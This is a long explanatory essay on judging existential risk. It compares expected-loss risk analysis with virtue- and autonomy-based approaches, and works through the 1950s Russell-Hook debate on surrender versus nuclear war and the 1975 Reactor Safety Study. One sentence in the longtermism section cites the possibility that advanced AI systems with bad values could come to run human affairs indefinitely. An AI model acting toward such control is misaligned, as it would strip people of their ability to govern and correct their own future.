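# Virtue, autonomy and the limits of risk analysis in thinking about existential risk

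## How existential risk is usually measured, and what this leaves open

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Most people who study these dangers use a method from engineering. They list what could go wrong, estimate the probability and harm of each disaster, and compare the results. Philosophers have proposed two other ways of judging these dangers, which Sandberg (2025) considers together in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*. One is to ask what running a risk shows about the character of the people who run it, or of humanity as a whole. The other is to ask who made the decision, and whether humanity still governs its own course.

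### What counts as an existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risks more briefly as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

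Both definitions cover extinction, but they also cover some futures in which billions of people stay alive. Ord sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia with "civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". A world tyranny counts as the third kind only if no one could ever overthrow it. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted only a decade as an endurable disaster, though a horrible one, because humanity could eventually recover.

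Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or holders of power become very hard or impossible to change. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, illustrate why such states matter so much with a golf ball that the wind blows back and forth across a putting green. The ball's position at any moment matters little, since it will soon be somewhere else, but if it drops into the hole, it stays there. Extinction and permanent tyranny would be like the hole, since humanity could not get out of either.

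Both definitions are less precise than they look. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, by Convergence Analysis, quotes Ord's explanation that he does not mean "humanity" to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*. Referring to life "on Earth" would not help either, because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, an uninhabitable Earth would be no existential catastrophe if people had already settled in comparable comfort on other planets. "Potential" is the hardest term, because calling a future a drastic loss of potential requires a view of what a good future would contain, which probability estimates cannot supply.

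### From three questions to one number

Quantitative risk analysis judges a hazard by listing possible outcomes and estimating the probability and size of the harm in each. The engineering consultants Kaplan and Garrick (1981) gave the classic statement of it in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They asked what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. The answers form a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), where *s* is a scenario, *p* its probability and *x* the damage. They define risk as the set of all these triplets. Paté-Cornell (2025) still uses this definition in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*.

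Many analysts then compress the set into a single figure, the expected loss. They multiply each outcome's probability by its harm and add up the products:

expected loss = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*x*ₙ

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an influential 1975 reactor study introduced this sense of "risk" into risk analysis, and this is now the word's standard technical meaning in many disciplines.

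Suppose a town is considering a chemical plant. Its engineers find three possible accidents, at most one of which could happen in any year.

| Scenario | Probability per year | Deaths | Probability × deaths | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10101 |
| Large leak | 0.001 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.00101 |
| Explosion | 0.00001 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

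The expected loss is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.25 deaths a year, or one death every four years on average. Suppose a rival design has only one possible accident, which kills one worker and has a probability of 0.25 a year. Its expected loss is the same, but it cannot destroy the town, and most people would want to know that before choosing between the designs.

Kaplan and Garrick made this complaint themselves. They called the slogan "risk is probability times consequence" misleading and preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. They wrote that "a single number is not a big enough concept" to communicate risk, and they would have kept the last column of the table, which an engineer can plot as a curve. Because analysts are also unsure of the probabilities, Kaplan and Garrick wanted a family of curves rather than just one, to show how confident the analyst was in each.

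On Kaplan and Garrick's account, a probability of extinction can be meaningful even though nobody can count past extinctions of humanity. They distinguished frequency, which is a matter of counting, from probability, which in their usage measures a state of knowledge. If a basket holds coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident that it will happen as that a blind draw will produce a coupon numbered 632 or lower. An analyst can be that confident about an event that has never happened and could happen only once.

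### Why a vast future swamps the sum

People with quite different moral views can use expected loss, but it fits best with consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to the value of their results. Those who apply it to existential risk are often also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger claim that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today.

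Greaves and colleagues suppose that humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving for the billion years or so that the Earth remains habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so survival for that long would mean 10¹⁷ people. A 0.1% chance of this gives 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, expected future people. Greaves and colleagues then consider an asteroid defence system that would cost $20 billion and might halve this century's chance of an extinction-level impact, from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplying that reduction of one in two million by 100 trillion people gives 50 million expected lives saved, at $400 each.

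For comparison, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that saving a life with antimalarial bednets, among the most cost-effective charitable programmes known, costs around $4,000. On these figures, defending against an impact that will almost certainly not happen does ten times as much good per dollar as providing bednets.

The effect is stronger when larger futures are considered. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that even a 0.01% credence in humanity's filling the Milky Way adds at least 10³² people to the expected total, so the largest scenario anyone takes seriously determines almost all of that total. At that scale, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion trillion, a change too small for anyone to estimate, would save a hundred million lives in expectation.

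The calculation treats a life that never begins as a loss. Some philosophers deny this because they think morality is about making people's lives go well and gives us no reason to create more people. Greaves and colleagues reply that these philosophers should still care about the far future, because extinction is not the only threat to it. If advanced AI systems with bad values came to run human affairs indefinitely, they would harm people who were going to exist anyway.

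Rejecting consequentialism does not defeat the argument either. Greaves and colleagues allow that a passer-by may refuse to wade into a pond for a child's football, even if fetching it would have the best results, but must wade in if the child is drowning, because the stakes are enormous and the sacrifice is small. They think preventing extinction resembles the drowning case. How much a person must give up to prevent extinction is a further question, and the answer changes when the sacrifice is no longer small.

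### What virtue and autonomy ask

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American warship dropped low-explosive charges to force up the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Ord, the crew had lost radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The heat was unbearable, and men were fainting. The captain ordered the torpedo made ready, saying that they would die but would not disgrace the navy, and the political officer consented. On any of the group's other three submarines, their agreement would have been enough to launch, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused his consent.

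A risk analyst would want to know how close the launch came and how many people a nuclear war would have killed. Someone might also ask whether the captain's readiness to die was courage or rashness, and whether it was just to risk strangers' lives for the honour of a navy. Who made the decision also matters, because three officers, without authority from Moscow, were in a position to make a choice that could have killed people everywhere.

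The questions about courage and justice concern virtue, a lasting character trait that disposes a person to act well for the right reasons. Aristotle placed each practical virtue between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. Athanassoulis and Ross (2010), in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Making Decisions about Risk*, apply his account to danger. Running into a zoo's lion enclosure to impress one's friends is rash, while standing one's ground against a lion so that one's children can escape is courageous. Telling the two apart takes practical wisdom, the skill of seeing what matters in a situation and choosing well where no rule settles the matter. Prudence, in the sense used here, is largely this skill applied to the future.

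Athanassoulis and Ross also describe a mother who could bet half her salary on a horse or spend it on food and heating for her children. If she bets, she acts just as badly whether the horse wins or loses. They overstate how far this departs from the consequentialist literature, which in their view judges risks by how things turn out. An analyst who calculates expected loss also judges the bet before the race, and would very likely condemn it too.

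More usefully, they distinguish between the person who decides, the person who may be harmed and the person who may benefit. They regard a risk as most troubling when one person decides and stands to gain while another bears the danger. In the chemical works example, the figure of 0.25 deaths a year is the same whether the dead are shareholders or neighbours who opposed the plant.

Autonomy means governing oneself by one's own reflection and choices. If two patients face the same odds in surgery but the surgeon asks only one for consent, the surgeon has wronged the other. Collective autonomy is the ability of a group, or of humanity, to reflect on its course and act on the result. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, raises the political questions of who should define a risk to society, who should evaluate it and when anyone may impose it. Kaplan and Garrick had pictured the end of a risk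 analysis as a choice between two designs, one safer and more expensive, with the question "Is it worth it to you?" That question works well for a customer, but it is much less clear who "you" are when the danger falls on the whole world, or on people not yet born.

Lock-in threatens collective autonomy even when the permanent arrangement is fairly decent, because later generations could reflect on it but no longer change it. People disagree about whether humanity as a whole can also have virtues. Sandberg quotes Ord's suggestion that "civilizational virtues" might have moral significance of their own, or might just be a useful way to diagnose humanity's weaknesses.

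### Three objections that are easy to confuse

Critics of quantitative risk analysis make at least three complaints: that the probabilities are unreliable, that the list of harms is incomplete, and that adding up probabilities and harms is the wrong kind of judgement. People often conflate these complaints, though answering one may not answer the others. Each of the eight cases below tests one or more of them.

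Hansson (2009), in *From the casino to the jungle*, uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating real decisions as if they were made at a roulette table, where anyone can work out the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory with three safety valves, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is one in a billion only if they fail independently, and a single fire could destroy them together. Engineers therefore also rely on wide safety margins and separate barriers, which give some protection against accidents that nobody has foreseen. Hansson wants to keep calculating probabilities and add such methods.

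Kaplan and Garrick replied that probability is meant for exactly those situations where data are scarce. For dangers that no one has thought of, they would add a line marked "other" to the table and estimate its probability from the fact that nothing of the kind has happened so far. This reasoning is sensible for reactors but much weaker for extinction, because people can only look back on a past in which humanity survived, however great the danger was.

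Better data would not satisfy a critic who thinks the analyst is counting the wrong things. A table of deaths leaves out lost freedom, ruined land and the unfairness of who suffers. Kaplan and Garrick allowed for several kinds of damage at once, so an analyst can always add columns. To get back to a single total, though, someone must decide how much freedom is worth how many lives. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make this charge against research on existential risk itself. The dominant approach, they argue, defines the harm as the loss of very large quantities of value, and does so on utilitarian, longtermist and transhumanist assumptions that most people do not share. (Transhumanists favour using technology to transform human nature.)

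Even if the probabilities were perfect and the list of harms complete, some critics would still object to adding up expected harms. One option exposes a single person to a 0.9 probability of death; another exposes each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so the sum favours the first option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a case where a concern for fairness might reasonably favour the second. It also compares throwing a brick at somebody from a high building with throwing one down without looking. An analyst could try to count intentions and violated rights as part of the outcomes, but some of the wrong lies in taking the risk at all, and if the careless thrower's brick hits nobody, there is no bad outcome to include it in.

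Calculations about the far future face the same objection, since tiny probabilities of enormous stakes outweigh everything else. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats tiny probabilities as a difficulty for non-consequentialists too. Someone who thinks an act is monstrous must also decide what to do about a one-in-a-billion chance of committing it.

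The critics also cannot simply replace the sum with a right not to bear risks that other people impose. Taken strictly, such a right would forbid anyone to drive through a town where other people live, and requiring unanimous consent would let any resident block any car. Any workable exception has to depend on how likely the harm is and what people gain by taking the risk, so the critics still need the analyst's estimates, even if they refuse to add them up.

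## Surrender or nuclear war: the argument over survival at any price, 1956 to 1962

By the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and people began to ask whether a war between them might kill everyone. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that if it might, it would be better to let the Soviet Union dominate the world than to fight. The American philosopher Sidney Hook, a socialist and a fierce anti-Communist, thought the West should keep its nuclear weapons and be ready to use them. They used almost no numbers, though much of their disagreement was about things a risk analyst would want to estimate.

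The exchange began in *The New Leader*, an American anti-Communist magazine. According to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 6733* (2004), S. M. Levitas of the magazine wrote to Russell on 10 April 1958, enclosing Hook's article "Foreign Policy for Survival", which had appeared three days earlier. Russell replied in May, and Hook answered him in the same issue. They had a second exchange in July, which the Russell Archives list as Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats". Their fullest statements came later, Russell's in a 1961 book and Hook's in a 1962 symposium.

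### What was new about the bomb

In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), the German philosopher Günther Anders divided history into three chapters, headed "All men are mortal", "All men are exterminable" and "Mankind as a whole is exterminable". He placed the Nazi death camps in the second chapter. He thought the hydrogen bomb had opened the third, in which human beings were mortal as a group as well as individually.

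Anders thought this changed the meaning of an ordinary death. People had always died within a human world that would outlast them and might remember them. If humanity perished, he argued, the past would go too, because nobody would be left for whom it had happened. He repeated the point a year later in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, where "mankind" includes everyone who has ever lived. The past would not literally disappear, since it would still be true after a nuclear war that Mozart had written operas. But extinction would end all memory of the dead and cut short whatever they had left for others to finish, and a table of expected deaths does not include these losses.

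He also attacked calculation itself. Machines that weigh profits against losses, he wrote, make the loss "finite, and hence justifiable", when the survival of the world should not be one factor among others. But treating the loss as infinite does not help. Any option with the slightest chance of extinction would then have an infinite expected loss, whether that chance was one in ten or one in a billion. Surrender also carried some chance of extinction, so the calculation would not even favour surrender.

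Anders's remarks about character hold up better. The work of a nuclear attack is divided among so many people that each can do a small job conscientiously without feeling responsible for the result. Anders thought that someone could repent of one murder but not of a million, because people's power to act had outgrown their power to imagine and feel. He therefore called for exercises in "moral imagination", but admitted he did not know whether anyone could stretch it far enough.

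### Russell's argument from reversibility

Opponents of surrender liked to quote Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary who demanded liberty or death. Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, replied that the slogan suited Henry because his death might have helped other people to become free, which a nuclear war could not do. Russell admitted that nobody knew how such a war would end. It might finish the species or leave scattered bands of plunderers, and at best it would produce harsh governments that rationed every necessity. On this last point he could cite the strategist Herman Kahn, who defended nuclear war in some circumstances but expected "disaster socialism" even if things went well.

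Russell then granted, for the sake of argument, that Communism was as bad as its worst enemies believed. Even then, he argued, later generations could improve it, as people had eventually reformed or ended the dreadful tyrannies of the past. But "neither Communism nor anti-Communism can be built upon a world of corpses". This is the argument from reversibility, which holds that we should choose whichever of two terrible outcomes people could later undo. Russell applied it equally to any Communist who would rather see humanity die than live under capitalism.

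The argument requires some prospect that Communist tyranny will end, even if it is intolerable while it lasts. Russell's only evidence for this was historical. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, he recalled citing Genghis Khan and Kublai Khan, who ruled a generation apart, the first horrible and the second admirable. He added that Hook could have cited plenty of cases that went the other way. Since history did not settle the question, Russell relied on the thought that any chance of a better world depends on hope. He conceded that this "was not a logical argument", but he expected most people to find it convincing.

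He conceded more than he had to, because someone can reasonably prefer tyranny to extinction without knowing that the tyranny will end. A fair chance that it will end may be enough, since there is no chance of recovering from extinction.

### Hook's replies

Russell also recalled that Hook thought Russian rule so dreadful that it would be better for the human race to die out. Hook was more careful in his contribution to the *Partisan Review* symposium *The Cold War and the West* (Hook, 1962). He wrote that human freedom was at stake, including the freedom to say no to tyranny, but he called it absurd to think that the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender. He argued that the balance of terror was holding and might continue to hold until both sides agreed to disarm under proper controls.

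Hook doubted that, if the West gave in, people living under world Communism could resist it as Europeans had resisted Hitler. Resistance to Hitler had depended on countries that were still free or still hostile to him, and none would remain after a worldwide surrender. A Communist dictatorship would also organise a false underground to destroy the real one. Above all, a government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could order any community to hand over its resistance fighters or face immediate destruction. The community would then comply by the same reasoning that had led the West to disarm, since nobody could survive a refusal.

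This is an early argument about lock-in, which later writers have studied in much more general terms. Russell expected humanity to emerge from a period of tyranny, while Hook described how escape might become impossible. Hook was not the first to raise this possibility. Printculture's *Spoken in 1945* quotes a passage from *The Question of German Guilt* in which the philosopher Karl Jaspers imagined dictatorship overtaking the English-speaking countries as well: "there would no longer be an outside, nor a liberation". Jaspers accepted that nobody could enslave humanity for ever, but called this a very distant comfort. He had himself depended on help from outside, as an American army reached Heidelberg in 1945 in time to save him and his wife from a concentration camp.

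Hook's reasons all concern revolt, but Russell had said that tyrannies are reformed *or* swept away. A regime that has crushed every opponent may still pass to milder heirs, as Genghis Khan's empire passed to his grandson Kublai, or its rulers may fall out among themselves. Some of Hook's opponents pointed out that Khrushchev had already replaced Stalin. Hook dismissed this as irrelevant, because people who thought nuclear war the greatest evil would have surrendered to Stalin as well. That is a fair point about their consistency, but it does not answer the suggestion that Communist rule could soften from within.

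Hook was less pessimistic about Communist countries than this argument suggests. At the end of his contribution, he wrote that the West's "best hope" was for the peoples of those countries to win their own freedom one day, encouraged by a strong, open society abroad. So he agreed with Russell that a Communist tyranny could end, provided that somewhere else stayed free.

Hook also denied that surrender would make the West safe. He argued that China, once it had nuclear weapons, might be less peaceable towards the Kremlin than the West had been, and the Western world could end up "both Red and Dead". He called the claim that a nuclear war would kill everyone "the sheerest dogmatism". He thought the losses would be tragic, but that how tragic would depend largely on what people did.

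Hook was the dogmatic one about the chance of war. He was convinced that there would be no nuclear war if the free world was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons, reasoning that Communist leaders would never start a war unless they expected an easy victory. That may have been a good description of the leaders, but it doesn't account for accidents, or for officers who launch without orders, as the captain of B-59 almost did later that year.

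### Jaspers and the appeal to character

Jaspers returned to these questions in a 1956 radio talk and then in a long book, published in English as *The Future of Mankind*. He saw two threats, the bomb and totalitarian rule. *Fate Is Not Blind* (1961), TIME's review of the book, quotes his comparison: "By one, we lose life; by the other, a life that is worth living." He thought neither loss was certain, because if one bomb fell, the rest might not all follow, and some people might survive. If fear of the bomb drove humanity into slavery, people might eventually regain their freedom. *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility* (Andrén, 2019) reports that he nevertheless considered the annihilation of humanity likely.

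Jaspers wanted states to give up part of their sovereignty to treaties and shared institutions. But he did not trust politicians to bring this about, or treaties to hold by themselves. He thought leaders could act responsibly only in a society of responsible individuals, so the change had to begin with how people lived, including whether they told the truth and how they treated their parents and children. Andrén sees the meaning of "responsibility" widening here, from answering for one's own conduct to answering for humanity as a whole. He also finds Jaspers's proposals of 1957 rather vague.

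The vagueness is a problem because a government facing an ultimatum over Berlin would learn little from being told to be truthful. Good character on one side may also achieve nothing if the other side does not share it. Jaspers knew this, and he rejected Gandhi's non-violence as a model because he thought Russia would have dealt with Gandhi as it dealt with Hungary in 1956, when Soviet troops crushed an uprising.

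Russell also traced the danger to character, especially to pride, suspicion, fear and love of power. Anders and Jaspers thought people were not frightened enough and that more fear would wake them up, but Russell disagreed. He had once owned a donkey whose outhouse caught fire, and it was so terrified that several strong men had to drag it out. He thought the great powers were behaving much like the donkey, each seeking safety in more weapons and so frightening the other into building more.

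Historians of ideas have recently returned to these writers. In *Nuclear existentialism*, Bousquet (2024) groups Jaspers and Anders with the political theorist Hans Morgenthau. On his reading, all three hoped that terror of the bomb would push individuals towards a fuller freedom. He doubts that the terror was useful or that history needed such a trial. He also describes earlier work by Rens van Munster and Casper Sylvest, who instead group Anders with Russell as "nuclear realists" because both thought the bomb made radical change in world politics necessary. The two groupings show that these writers' views about fear had little to do with their political conclusions.

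### Can freedom matter more than survival?

If freedom is valuable because people enjoy it, extinction destroys it more thoroughly than any dictator could. Some of Hook's opponents went further and said that right and wrong lose their meaning if nobody survives. Hook was right to think this a fallacy, because a guard who tortures a prisoner in the last hour of the world still does something wrong.

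Hook also cited the Jews who died fighting in the Warsaw Ghetto. They are a hard case for Russell, who had written that dying for a cause shows mere fanaticism if the death is practically certain not to promote it. The fighters had almost no chance of winning, yet few people would call them fanatics. Judged by their character, they were brave, and the hopelessness of their position makes them seem braver.

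But they were fighting people who had come to kill them, and they did not endanger the rest of the world. *Quick and the Dead*, an essay in the magazine *Worldview*, says a man may choose to die for the sake of other people's lives, but may not take part in the suicide of the human race. The political theorist Hannah Arendt drew the same distinction in a passage quoted on the website WIST. She suspected people who said "better dead than red" of bad faith. But she was equally critical of "better red than dead", because an old truth that no longer applies "does not become any truer by being stood on its head".

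The *Worldview* essay also maintains that having no world could never be better than having one. That seems too strong, since a world in which everyone was tormented endlessly might well be worse than an empty one. But life under Khrushchev was nothing like that, so anyone who would have risked extinction to avoid living under him needs a different argument.

Hook wrote that if fear of a nuclear holocaust justifies giving in, those who died fighting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected them to die. He added that if survival on any terms is the aim, it can make no difference whether a war is just. His challenge works against people who would accept anything to live. But someone who thinks freedom is worth a great many lives, though not everyone's, can answer that the soldiers who fought Hitler expected the world to outlast the war. Hook anticipated this answer and replied that there was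 reason to expect the free world to survive a nuclear war too. His reply shifts the argument from what freedom is worth to whether the free world would survive.

### Choosing for neutrals and for later generations

Even if Americans and Russians were willing to die, the fallout would not stop at their borders. Russell asked what right they had to kill people in India and Africa who wanted only to be left alone, and whether democracy required the consent of the uncommitted nations. He thought Britain, though an American ally, had hardly more say. Aircrews on American bases there took orders directly from Washington, and those orders could lead to the death of the British population within an hour.

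Consent alone cannot decide between surrender and risking nuclear war, because either choice would have been made partly for people who had no say in it. Nobody can ask the unborn for their consent to a nuclear war, and the philosopher Hans Jonas and the writer Jonathan Schell later argued that no generation may stake humanity's existence at all. But surrender would also have forced Indians and everyone's grandchildren to live under world Communism.

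If people surrendered to a tyranny that might end, later generations could still change their minds and come to govern themselves, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. If the tyranny were permanent, both options would destroy collective autonomy, and the choice would depend on whether life without it was still worth living.

### How much of the quarrel was about facts?

A simple model helps to separate the facts from the values. Suppose that holding out leads either to a free future or to extinction, and that surrender leads to a tyranny that either ends or lasts for ever. Give a free future the value 1, extinction 0 and permanent tyranny *t*. Let *e* be the probability that holding out ends in extinction, and *r* the probability that the tyranny ends. If the years lost to a temporary tyranny count for little by comparison, holding out is worth 1 − *e* and surrender is worth *r*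 + (1 − *r*)*t*. Surrender is then better when

*e* > (1 − *r*)(1 − *t*)

For someone who thinks permanent tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction, *t* is 0. If she is 99% sure that the tyranny would end, she should prefer surrender once the risk of extinction from holding out exceeds 1%. If she is only 50% sure, that risk has to exceed 50%. Hook's warning about China adds a risk of extinction from surrender. If that risk were 5%, the 1% threshold would rise to about 6%.

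Here *t* is a value judgement, while *e* and *r* are estimates of fact. The number of people who might live in the future does not appear, because extinction and permanent tyranny would both cost humanity a free future, whatever its size. Russell and Hook could have agreed completely about *t* and still recommended opposite policies. Values could also settle the matter, but only for someone with an extreme view. For example, if permanent tyranny is as far below extinction as a free future is above it, *t* is −1, and with *r* at 50% no risk of extinction is high enough to justify surrender.

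The model leaves out much, including the neutrals' rights and the hundreds of millions who might die in a war that humanity survived. But it supports a complaint the critic Irving Howe (1962) made in the same symposium, that campaigners for unilateral disarmament relied on moral absolutes and made little effort to estimate how their proposals would affect the balance of power. Howe was just as opposed to an anti-Communist crusade that might end in nuclear war.

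Hook had the stronger argument about the danger of extinction at the time. Bousquet points out that humanity destroying itself became conceivable in practice only with the thermonuclear bomb and the parity in arsenals that followed in the mid-1960s. This counts more against Jaspers, who thought annihilation likely, than against Russell, who wrote only that a nuclear war might end the species. But Hook was defending a policy that would keep those arsenals in place for as long as the balance of terror lasted, so he also had to justify the larger risk that came later.

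It is harder to say how long Communist rule would have lasted after a surrender. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a nuclear war, after its own leader had tried to reform it, which is roughly what Russell's view of history would suggest. But rich and well-armed free countries still existed outside it, which was Hook's condition. Russell and Hook disagreed about what would happen under a single nuclear-armed tyranny with no countries left outside it, and that has never occurred.

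## Nuclear reactors and their waste: what probability times harm leaves out

Russell and Hook argued about nuclear war almost without numbers. When Americans began to argue about nuclear power stations a decade later, their government paid for numerical estimates of the risk. A reactor accident is not an existential risk, since even the worst would leave most of the world unharmed. But the engineers who made these estimates had to give a probability for a disaster that had never happened, as anyone who studies the risk of human extinction must. The engineers' critics also raised many of the objections that people now make to estimates of existential risk.

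The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the work in 1972. Its officials wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the project. By the time he finished, the newly created NRC had taken over as regulator. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took sixty people three years and cost about $4 million.

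### How to calculate a disaster that has never happened

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the fragments of split uranium atoms are radioactive. If nothing carries the heat away, the fuel melts, and only melting fuel can release large amounts of radioactivity. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, so Rasmussen's team needed a way to estimate the probability of one from records of how often pumps, valves and generators failed.

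They used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts from a failed system and works backward through everything that could have made it fail.

A reactor's safety systems need alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls that switch it on. Losing either stops them, so the analyst joins the two with an "or" gate and adds the probabilities. In the team's illustration, each loss has a probability of 0.001, which gives 0.002 for a loss of power. Alternating current can come from the public grid or from the plant's diesel generators and is lost only if both fail, so here the analyst uses an "and" gate and multiplies. If the grid fails one time in 50 when the plant needs it and the diesels one time in 20 (invented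 figures, like those that follow), the probability that both fail is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001.

Suppose next that a large cooling pipe bursts once in 10,000 years and that the emergency cooling, when it has power, fails one time in 100. The event tree then has two branches that end in a meltdown.

| After the pipe bursts | Calculation | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Power fails, so emergency cooling cannot run | 0.0001 × 0.002 | 0.0000002 |
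| Power works, but emergency cooling fails | 0.0001 × 0.998 × 0.01 | about 0.000001 |
| The core melts by either route | sum of the two | about 0.0000012 |

A burst pipe would therefore melt this core about once in 830,000 years. Rasmussen's team examined thousands of such paths. They then combined the possible releases with different weather and different numbers of people nearby, which gave 140,000 cases to calculate.

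As with the factory's three safety valves, the multiplication is right only if the grid and the diesels fail independently. A flood that disabled both, with a probability of 0.005, would raise the chance of losing alternating current from 0.001 to about 0.006. This risk might not show up in the separate records of the grid and the diesels. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded nearly all the diesel generators. Rasmussen's team spent much of their effort looking for such shared causes, but admitted that nobody can prove a tree complete. They also could not fully cover sabotage, because they found no convincing way to estimate how likely it was.

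### A meteor, a review and an accident

The team put the probability of a meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant one chance in 200 each year. The most likely kind of meltdown would kill nobody. Someone living near a reactor had one chance in five billion per year of dying in an accident there, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident. Among the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a reactor site, reactor accidents would therefore cause an expected 0.003 deaths a year. The chance that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people was one in a million per year, about the same as the chance that a meteor would kill that many by hitting an American population centre.

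These figures cover only people who would die soon after the accident. The team explained that delayed effects were hard to compare because nobody had figures for those of fires or dam failures. They estimated that an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor per year would cause about 170 extra cancers a year for a few decades, or several thousand in all. With 100 reactors, the yearly chance of such an accident is one in 10,000. By the team's estimates, then, an accident that would eventually give more than 1,000 people cancer was about a hundred times as likely as the meteor strike.

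In 1977, after the congressman Morris Udall had expressed misgivings, the NRC asked an outside group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) accepted the method in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They argued that event trees and fault trees are applied logic and that the NRC should use them more. The trees had already exposed a valve problem that contributed more than anything else to the chance of a meltdown in one type of reactor, and engineers had since dealt with it.

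Lewis and colleagues rejected the confidence of Rasmussen's team, which had claimed to know its probabilities to within a factor of about five either way. They thought this range "greatly understated" because the data were thin, the team had not dealt adequately with shared causes of failure, and some of the statistics were wrong. They could not tell whether the true probability of a meltdown was higher or lower than the estimate. The team had not allowed for operators improvising in an emergency, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and this made reactors look more dangerous than they were. But the reviewers also doubted that fires, earthquakes and human mistakes added as little to the risk as the team supposed. Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when Robert MacNeil asked him, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, whether the findings might be right with no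 way of measuring whether they were.

The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's results were too optimistic by a factor of four at most, and were probably too pessimistic. The NRC sided with Lewis. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall estimate as reliable. The commission still supported wider use of the method.

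Ten weeks later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped. Rasmussen's team had used the trees to find that small leaks and human error, both of which played a part in this accident, contributed much of the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to this finding.

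Rasmussen's overall estimate of the chance of a melt did less well. Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest commercial reactors, and his estimate implied about a 1.5% chance of a melt in that time. One unlikely event doesn't refute an estimate, but we would expect to see such events now and then if analysts were too sure of themselves.

### Winner's objection to the word "risk"

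An engineer could accept everything in the Lewis review and work on a better estimate. The political theorist Langdon Winner had a complaint that would remain even if the estimate were perfect. Winner (1986) devotes a chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor* to it, titled "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby" after a folktale in which a rabbit punches a tar figure and gets more stuck with every blow.

Winner contrasts risks with hazards. If there is a deep pit beside the path that children take to school, somebody ought to fill it or fence it off. But once people call the pit a risk, they start asking how probable a fall is, what a fence would cost, and whether the children are in more danger crossing the road, while the pit stays open. We try to get rid of hazards, Winner argues, but we *take* risks, as investors and gamblers do, in the hope of gaining something. People who agree to discuss a factory's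 smoke as a risk have therefore accepted, without noticing, that the smoke must be weighed against some good and that they themselves receive part of that good. Winner compares them to a newcomer in Las Vegas who sits down to poker with a stacked deck. He advises them to talk about pollution or justice instead of risk.

This exaggerates what the word "risk" implies, since people speak of the risk of flooding without supposing that anyone benefits from floods. Changing the word also doesn't remove the trade-off. Fencing a pit costs very little, but a city that closes a reactor has to get its electricity from somewhere else, and in the 1970s that often meant coal, whose smoke kills people. Winner accepts the word "risk" where the harm really is uncertain, as he thought it was with early experiments on recombinant DNA, so he should accept it for reactor accidents too.

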